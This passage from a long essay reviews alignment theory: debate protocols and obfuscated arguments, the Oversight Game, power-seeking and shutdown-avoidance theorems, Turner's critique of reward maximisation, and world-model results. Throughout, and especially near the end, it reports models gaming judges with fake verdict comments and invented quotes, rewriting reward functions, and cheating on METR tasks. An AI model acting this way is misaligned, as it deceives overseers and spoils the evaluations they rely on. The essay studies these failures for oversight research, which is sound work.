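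MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't carry out a trick over several steps. The agent may take the first step because that step earns approval for other reasons, and then be able to exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks. They also warn that a model might pursue them because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. The theorem can't establish whether learned policies follow the incentives in a diagram at all.

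In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues concede that analysts often assume a causal graph without much justification, and they propose testing the graph by experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

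In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse many trials to learn this. If it starts choosing left, its policy depends on where the cheese is. From enough experiments of this kind, and under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

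Under this definition, a reinforcement learning training process counts as an agent, because it would produce a different policy if the designer changed what the actions do and trained again. The finished policy generally doesn't count, because it is frozen and would keep acting as before. This suits MONA's theorem, which concerns what training rewards. It also means that a graph that is correct for the training process may not describe the trained model.

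*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm gives inconsistent answers. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent if the model includes separate variables for how the mouse chooses and how the cheese's position is set, but finds none if the model omits them, although the two models are essentially the same. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent utilities, and it classifies a system as either an agent or not, though goal-directedness may be a matter of degree. Kenton and colleagues can therefore check the arrows between the variables an analyst has chosen, but their experiments can't reveal a route to the reward through something the analyst never thought to measure.

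## Can game theory support human oversight of stronger systems?

MONA works only while an overseer can tell whether each step is sensible. Debate is meant for work the overseer can't judge unaided. Two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In Wentworth's story, Bob works on debate, which stands for research that gives quick results and leads nowhere.

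### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of a debate game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent wins exactly when the other loses. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because they may give the same answer. Developers need the debates only during training, and afterwards the system can answer directly.

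Suppose two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't hear other arguments, such as those about beaches or the weather. A debate follows a single path through all the possible arguments, and if both agents are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the paths they didn't take. Similarly, an amateur can judge two Go professionals by letting them play and looking at the score.

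The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both agents would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, ordinary training would come close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and the agents would be about as capable as ones trained without debate. They said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

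### What a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Their judge $H$ is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, it can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model proposes a solution $x$ and the judge just checks it, the pair can handle a larger class, NP. Adding a rebuttal $y$ extends the class again, because a proposal now wins only if it survives every possible rebuttal. With many turns, the answer is "yes" exactly when

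$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

The first agent has an opening statement after which it can answer any reply the second makes, and so on until the judge agrees. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

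Counting primes shows how this works. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, with 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper half. Suppose an agent claims there are 173. It must also give a count for each half, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its opponent points to a wrong one, and they divide that half again. After ten divisions, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty divisions.

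According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any problem that a debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about $\log n$ places in the transcript, where $n$ is the length of the question.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues called them "analogies only". In their first experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, which made honesty easier to defend than it is in most arguments.

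### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges. They fixed several faults in the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. The summary in BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post, includes the admission "We don't have a fix".

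Lying can be easier than refuting the lie. In the standard example, a large number $N$ is the product of two secret primes. A well-known test quickly shows that $N$ isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says that $N$ is prime, divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt N$ into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false. But to find out which, the opponent would have to factor $N$, and RSA encryption is secure only because nobody can do that efficiently. If the opponent guesses, it has a 10% chance of choosing the right range, and only a 1% chance of choosing correctly both times if that range is divided into ten again.

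*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) introduced a version of debate in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

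### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One player, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. They then repeat these steps:

1. The prover bets that the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
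2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The bet pays the prover in proportion to the gap between the earlier probability and the one that the new estimates imply. If the prover bet in the wrong direction, it loses that amount. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

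In the factoring example, the estimator is sure that exactly one of the ten assertions is false, but doesn't know which, so it gives each a probability of 90%. The prover now picks a range and bets that 90% is too low. If a judge could check that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time:

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

To make a profit, the prover would need to know where its own argument fails. It doesn't, so it gains nothing by obfuscating.

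The drawback appears when $N$ really is prime and the prover honestly offers the same ten assertions. A dishonest estimator can again say 90% for each. Every estimate is off by only 0.1, although the conclusion they imply is completely wrong, so the honest prover can win very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

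$$P(\text{conclusion wrong})\le\rho\,\epsilon.$$

The ten ranges have $\rho=10$, because one wrong assertion ruins the conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug can be much sturdier. If 200 out of 300 studies are favourable, 50 of the 200 have to fail before the majority disappears. Each favourable study then fails with probability 1/4 and the conclusion fails for certain, so $\rho=4$. Mathematical proofs tend to be fragile in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument separately.

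They proved two things about a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims. First, a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims and has a stable argument can earn an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. Second, for every prover there is an estimator, using a bounded multiple of the prover's computation, that holds the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{prover answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

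where $\eta$ is a small error. The second result doesn't need stability. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it doesn't reward a false one.

The second result shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure in the proof requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, this factor is more than a billion.

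An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and repaired the error. Defenders of formal work promise this kind of correction. Problems may be harder to fix in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and they report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

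### Debates between language models

In 2024 experiments, debate helped weak judges when the debaters could quote a text the judges couldn't see, but did little when the judges could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to win also made judges more accurate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In a control condition called consultancy, a single model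 argued for one of the statements.

| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People clearly gained from the debates, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. When the second question concerned a related point that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. These figures are poor by the standard of Beth Barnes's human experiments, which aimed for judges who reach the right answer very reliably. They also come from models not trained to debate.

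*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. The group later added mathematics problems, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

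Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. This result fits poorly with the theory, in which more turns let the judge settle harder questions. The mismatch matters less if the extra turns help mainly during training, which this experiment didn't include.

### What happens in training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged each solution eight times without seeing the correct answer. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic, and the judge read the critique before voting. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the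 rest.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to fool the judge, often by inserting comments that imitated the judge's own verdict. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx0.45.$$

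The stability is worth more than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers, developers couldn't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop.

The success depended on a word limit that did not come from any theorem. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In *Research update*, Wells and colleagues (2026) likewise found that debate training made answers more accurate while the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

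Adding a rebuttal did make the judge's verdicts more reliable in one case, when the DeepMind group weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning. But the critic had started inventing quotations, and the solver responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations. This seems unlikely to be the honest equilibrium Irving and colleagues had in mind.

Researchers also disagree about whether both sides need training. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) simulated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best. Improving both debaters worked no better than improving only the solver against a fixed critic. In the DeepMind group's preliminary runs, a fixed critic did about as well as no critic, or worse. The two groups used different methods and tasks, so both may be right.

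### A model that can ask first

Debate improves the judge's verdict, but a busy person also has to decide when to check the AI's actions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies that decision by extending the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, a fixed AI system proposes an action, and a controlling layer chooses either to *play*, which carries out the action, or to *ask*. At the same time, a human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the human oversees.

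Overman and Bayati call the alignment condition a Markov potential game. It requires a shared function $\Phi$ that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each player's value then has two parts:

$$V^{AI}=\Phi+U^{AI}(\pi_H),\qquad V^{H}=\Phi+U^{H}(\pi_{AI}).$$

The AI can't affect $U^{AI}$, so if it gains by playing instead of asking, $\Phi$ must have risen, which also benefits the human. Under the theorem, then, greater autonomy can't benefit the AI at the human's expense.

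But the AI's strategy also affects $U^H$, and a harmful action could lower $U^H$ by more than $\Phi$ rises. Overman and Bayati exclude this with an "ask-burden" assumption, which they motivate by the burden of asking. For the argument to work, $U^H$ must not fall when the AI asks less often. That requirement rules out much of what an overseer would fear, which is that the AI does better by acting alone while the human does worse. They treat the conditions as specifications that a designer should build into the rewards. They also intend the game for cases where people trust a system too much or can't keep up with it, not for a system trying to escape control.

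In the first experiment, an agent learned a route across a grid before lava was placed in its way. The simulated human didn't know the goal and picked random actions that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the human near the lava and act on its own elsewhere, while the human learned to oversee the agent near the lava and trust it elsewhere. The agent reached its goal without touching the lava. The second experiment used office-style tasks with vague instructions, where an assistant might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety violations, but a 30-billion-parameter language model played the human, so the result doesn't show how a tired person would respond to the agent's questions.

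### Equilibrium and training

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses its theorem to justify training by self-play, because the player with the correct answer can always obtain the higher expected payoff. A strategy that achieves this payoff exists, but training may not find it.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate shows how close training would have to come. It covers a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. Suppose $\rho=4$, $d=5$, and developers want the prover to be right more than 95% of the time. The theorem then requires that neither player could gain more than

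$$\frac{0.01}{4^{6}}\approx0.0000024$$

by changing strategy, although the last round alone can be worth almost 1. Nobody can measure a trained language model that precisely. Kenton and colleagues did play earlier and later versions of their debaters against each other, and found that both had roughly stopped improving after 40% of training. Yet when they trained the critic on correct answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately. So it had abilities that it wasn't using to persuade the judge of the truth.

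Reaching equilibrium could also make matters worse. The critic that won with long critiques was probably getting closer to the equilibrium of the game it was trained on, where the payoff is the vote of a judge who favors length. The theorems describe a different game, in which the judge is right about the final question. More thorough training can't close that gap and may widen it. The Oversight Game has a related weakness. Players who learn independently in a potential game do approach some equilibrium, but it can be a bad one, such as the one where the owner always puts out the red mug.

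Collusion is less of a problem in debate than in most games with two AI players, because the rewards always add up to the same total, so the debaters can't both gain by cooperating. This protects the judge only if the debaters are trying to win. A model with another aim might deliberately leave a copy's false answer unchallenged. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This result is encouraging, but a hidden aim that a model has learned might be much harder to correct than an instruction in its prompt.

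Defenders reply that a designer can change the game when the equilibrium is bad, as the DeepMind group did with its word limit. *Alignment as equilibrium design*, a 2026 post accompanying a technical paper, generalises this approach using the economist Gary Becker's theory that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In its setup, one model solves problems, another audits the answers, and a more resource-intensive procedure, such as debate, settles disputes. An algorithm adjusts the penalties during training. In tests on coding agents, the best version reduced made-up solutions by about 32% compared with the strongest main baseline.

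A small calculation shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose a solver is 30% sure of its answer. It earns 1 if the answer is right or if nobody catches the mistake, loses $F$ if the auditor catches it, and earns 0 for admitting that it doesn't know. If the auditor catches a proportion $c$ of mistakes, answering is worth

$$0.3+0.7\,[(1-c)-cF].$$

With $c=0.5$, a penalty of 1 makes answering worth 0.3, so the solver guesses. A penalty of 3 makes answering worth −0.4, so the solver admits it doesn't know. But if nobody can recognise a mistake, $c$ is 0 and answering is worth 1 whatever the penalty.

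A commenter on the post made essentially this objection, arguing that designers can ignore a model's character and reward good results if they have a reliable way to check answers. Without one, they need the model to behave well where nobody can check, so they must think about how its training generalises. The author replied that strategic interaction between models provides an additional training signal and doesn't compete with other methods. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it concedes the case critics care about most, where answers can't be reliably checked. The post also assumes that the players don't collude and, initially, that the procedure for settling disputes gives the right answer.

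In a discussion of prover-estimator debate, one defender addressed the harder case by arguing that current language models already carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions, so what matters is how many resources it takes to make this more reliable by training with debate. If so, debate doesn't have to settle every question that people can't check. But the guarantee then depends on how neural networks generalise, which neither the PSPACE theorem nor the prover-estimator theorem covers.

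## Do theorems about ideal agents apply to trained neural networks?

The guarantees for debate hold for players at or near an equilibrium, but training may not bring a real network there. Much of the theory built on borrowed formalisms has the same gap, because a theorem about the best possible agent applies to a trained network only if training makes the network resemble that agent.

Some researchers admire the theorems but work on other things for this reason. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He thinks they describe a good assistant well, and he isn't bothered that such an assistant would eventually stop deferring to people. But describing a good assistant isn't enough to build one.

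### The program that training finds

Deep learning adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well on a set of examples. Shah regards this as a search over programs. The intelligent thing is the program that the search finds, so that program would have to reason as an assistance game prescribes, by tracking what its owner might want and narrowing the possibilities as it watches him. Nobody knows how to make it do so. Designers can only constrain what the program does on the training examples, and many programs that behave the same on those examples reason differently.

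Suppose during training the owner always thanks the kitchen robot for the right drink and never for the wrong one. One program keeps a probability for each drink he might want and treats his thanks as evidence. Another repeats whatever last earned thanks. The designer can't tell the two programs apart until one morning the owner politely thanks the robot for a cocoa and leaves it untouched. The first program may treat the full cup as evidence that he didn't want cocoa, despite his thanks, while the second keeps serving it.

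Shah also notes that an assistance game needs an explicit probability distribution over an enormous space of possible rewards. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone has good techniques for specifying one.

His position resembles the streetlight objection, but he doesn't accuse anyone of choosing an easy problem. His doubt depends on how companies happen to build AI, and he would be excited about assistance games if the most capable systems came from explicit planning or search. Unlike a language model that learns to chat from rewards alone, AssistanceZero comes fairly close to that design, because its search uses explicit predictions of the player's goal.

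The power-seeking theorems are a good test of how much this gap matters because they concern behaviour that people fear, and because their main author tried to extend them to trained networks and later came to oppose how people used them. Shah and Critch co-authored the first paper with him.

### Three outcomes against one

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to help it prove a mathematical conjecture. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued more generally that machines with very different goals would all benefit from gaining power. Sceptics, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, suspected that people who feared this were projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) addressed the question without relying on psychology, by examining what the best policy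 looks like for most reward functions.

Suppose the kitchen robot can either let its owner switch it off for good or go into the hallway. From the hallway it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. The robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. If we draw the rewards for the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so three times in four the robot has to go through the hallway to reach the best one.

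The proof rearranges rewards instead of drawing them at random. Any four different rewards, say 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of them "off" gets the 3, and in the other 18 a room does. Whenever "off" is best, swapping its reward with a room's produces an assignment under which the robot should leave. Mathematicians call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit it is true of at least as many reward functions as its reverse is.

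They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, taken over many possible wants:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the agent's best possible discounted return from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$ itself, and the fraction in front keeps the result bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the hallway has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

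The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With $\gamma=0$, only the next state's reward counts, and that state is either "off" or "hallway". If the two rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the tendency disappears. This agrees with the reasoning behind MONA, which also removes an incentive by making an agent short-sighted.

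Turner and colleagues concluded that agents with optimal policies for average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. The same argument shows that in Pac-Man most reward functions make it best to avoid the nearest ghost, including many unrelated to the game's real score. The theorem doesn't rely on human instinct, so it does address the sceptics' suspicion that the idea of agents resisting deactivation comes from there.

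The theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is weaker than the title suggests. It covers finite MDPs in which the agent observes the full state and acts optimally. It also counts reward functions, which developers don't choose at random. A function that rewards a robot most for staying in the garage forever counts as much as a sensible one, though nobody would choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take it away from others.

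The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose the robot can choose whether to be in the kitchen, the garden or the garage when its owner switches it off, and the modeller lists these as three separate outcomes. There are now three ways to be off and three ways to be on, so staying on no longer has an advantage. Turner would presumably reply that a working machine can bring about vastly more outcomes than one that is switched off. That is very plausible, but it is an assumption about the world that the theorem depends on.

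### Agents that fall short of the best

An optimal policy lists the best action for every possible state. One critic of the theorems called such a policy a cheat sheet and said having one is quite different from being skilled at a task. Trained networks have no such list and must generalise from limited experience.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement of optimality. They consider any process that takes a setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. Let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes and $B$ the larger one. The process is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for every setting that leads it to choose $A$, there are $n$ rearranged settings that lead it to choose $B$, all of them distinct. In every orbit it then follows that

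$$\#\{\theta: B\text{ more likely than }A\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\theta: A\text{ more likely than }B\}.$$

The robot at the hallway door has $n=3$, because the reward for "off" can be swapped with the reward for any of three rooms, which gives the same 18-to-6 split as before. Boltzmann-rational agents, like the coffee drinker, also qualify, as do agents that accept any outcome above some threshold. An agent that always walks into the ghost doesn't qualify, because no change of setting affects what it does.

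The agents in two of the paper's other examples satisfy the definition of "seeking" power, though nobody would say that they are after it. One picks an outcome at random and ignores its setting. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Both usually end up in the larger set because it is larger. This kind of tendency isn't evidence of a dangerous aim, though an agent that shows it may have one.

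The result applies to trained networks only if the whole training process is retargetable, meaning that a different reward function would reliably produce a network that does different things. Turner and Tadepalli analyze the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that was long very hard for AI systems, and speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. This is somewhat plausible, since few people would use a method that couldn't be applied to new tasks. But users only need to redirect a method among tasks that somebody wants done. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards, and nearly all of those are nonsense that no one will train on.

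The paper also contains a footnote warning that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Turner made the condition explicit in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on. Whether learned policies do optimise that function became his main concern.

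### What a reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022, Turner went back to what the training algorithm actually calculates. The simplest algorithm of the relevant kind, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters $\theta$ after an action $a$ in state $s$ as follows:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The step size $\alpha$ is a small constant, and the reward $r$ determines how far the parameters move.

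Suppose a network makes either coffee or tea, and its only parameter is the log-odds of coffee. The parameter starts at 0, so the two drinks are equally likely. The network makes coffee. With a learning rate of $\alpha=0.2$ and a reward of $r=1$, the parameter rises to 0.1 and the probability of coffee to 52.5%. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 55%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. The reward only determines how much the parameter changes, and the network never receives it as an input or a goal.

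The change strengthens whatever inside the network led to the coffee. That might be a response to the owner's sleepy face, a habit of filling cups with something brown, or, in a sophisticated network, a plan to increase reward. All three earn the same reward. Turner thought the third was unlikely and that people had assumed it because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task and get no reward. His example is an agent trained to eat pizza that would rather get the reward without eating any.

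A note he added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

If he is right, the power-seeking theorems don't describe trained networks, because they establish what is best under a reward function, whereas a trained network pursues whatever its training strengthened. Turner drew this conclusion himself. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his popular account of the first theorem. He called the account correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". In Turner (2024), *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that thinking of RL agents as reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving those theorems.

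The same essay attacks arguments that count possibilities in general, and in particular the claim that training will probably produce a schemer (a system that pretends to share its developers' aims) because more possible goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. The essay compares this to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The network succeeds because training strongly favours some functions over others. Counting functions would lead us to predict failure, since there are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that fits the examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong.

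Turner includes his own two theorems among the irrelevant counting arguments, which seems slightly too harsh on the mathematics. The theorems count reward functions, not networks, so the addition example doesn't refute them. But the example does undermine the inference that made people care about them, from "most reward functions favour this" to "we should expect this from the systems we train". Defenders of the scheming argument reply that they never meant to count functions and had in mind parameter settings or the length of programs. Turner answers that nobody understands a network's parameters well enough to do that count.

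### Objections to the objection

One of several objections from readers of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* was that engineers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, even if training falls short. The commenter argued that if a design would be dangerous when it worked perfectly, it would be odd to rely on its imperfections for safety, and compared this to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations leave out some errors.

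This is a good point about systems whose reward is wrong, but a weaker defence of the theorems, because an imperfect network may also fail at the long-range planning that makes power useful.

A second objection concerns planning. AlphaZero searches through future moves, and one commenter argued that with enough search it converges on the true result of the game, however its network evaluates positions. Turner replied that in practice most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its learned evaluation of positions, so the whole system still needn't aim at the reward. They agree that a system whose strength came mostly from searching directly for reward would be a reward optimiser. They disagree about how much of the strength comes from such search, which could vary between systems. Shah's position also depends on the role of search, because explicit search would make assistance games easier to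 apply and the fear of reward maximisers easier to justify.

The objection that has held up best is that a capable network may learn to adapt to whatever earns reward in each new situation, because that works across many kinds of task. Even a training algorithm as simple as REINFORCE can produce a network that plans. Turner has since withdrawn his earlier argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the network could have a concept of reward. Language models learn about reward, and about machines that seek it, from text before their reinforcement learning begins. He now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

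His argument therefore works best against people who think reinforcement learning creates reward maximisers by definition. No theorem in this debate settles whether it does so in practice, which is an empirical question.

### What a capable agent has to know

Some theorems avoid Turner's criticism because they start from what an agent can do and don't mention reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover the model from the agent's choices.

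For example, suppose the kitchen robot's kettle has a loose switch and boils on 70% of presses. The robot must press the switch ten times and can choose between two goals: "at most 6 boils" and "more than 6". The second succeeds 65% of the time, so a competent robot chooses it. If the dividing line moves up by one, "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time, so the robot chooses that instead. Someone who saw only these choices could work out that the kettle boils about 70% of the time. With a hundred presses the estimate would be more precise, so a robot that handles longer goals well must have a more accurate model.

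The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent comes close to the best possible success rate on goals that take several steps. An agent that can always get back to an earlier state can't be switched off for good, so the proof excludes the permanent shutdown that the power-seeking theorems rely on. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to randomness.

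The theorem applies to a trained network, just as it does to a hand-built planner, if the network is capable enough. Because a policy is a function of the network's activations, Richens and his co-authors conclude that the activations must encode the world model, and they see this as support for interpretability research. Earlier experiments had also suggested that networks form such models. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board.

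This answers the complaint that theorems about ideal agents never apply to neural networks, but only about what a network knows. A network that can predict what happens when someone presses its off switch has the knowledge it needs to resist. It may still have no inclination to do so, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

### Models that cheat

Turner distinguishes two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing code that returns the expected answer to each test. In reward optimisation, it pursues the score for its own sake, for example by altering the program that calculates it. Through 2025 he saw many cases of specification gaming but almost none of reward optimisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that year, often cut corners when he used it. The 2024 study led by Denison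 moved a model gradually from mild gaming, such as flattery, to more blatant kinds, but the model rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

Cheating has since become common enough to spoil measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat, and that it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers its test unreliable at the upper figure. OpenAI had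 to approve METR's post before publication, but OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges instances of cheating, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

This is specification gaming on a large scale. A model that exploits a loophole in a coding task may have the score as its goal, or it may have learned that loopholes are an acceptable way to finish tasks. Both motives produce the same behaviour, as with the three coffee drinkers in Armstrong and Mindermann's example. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle which motive it has, because a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well.

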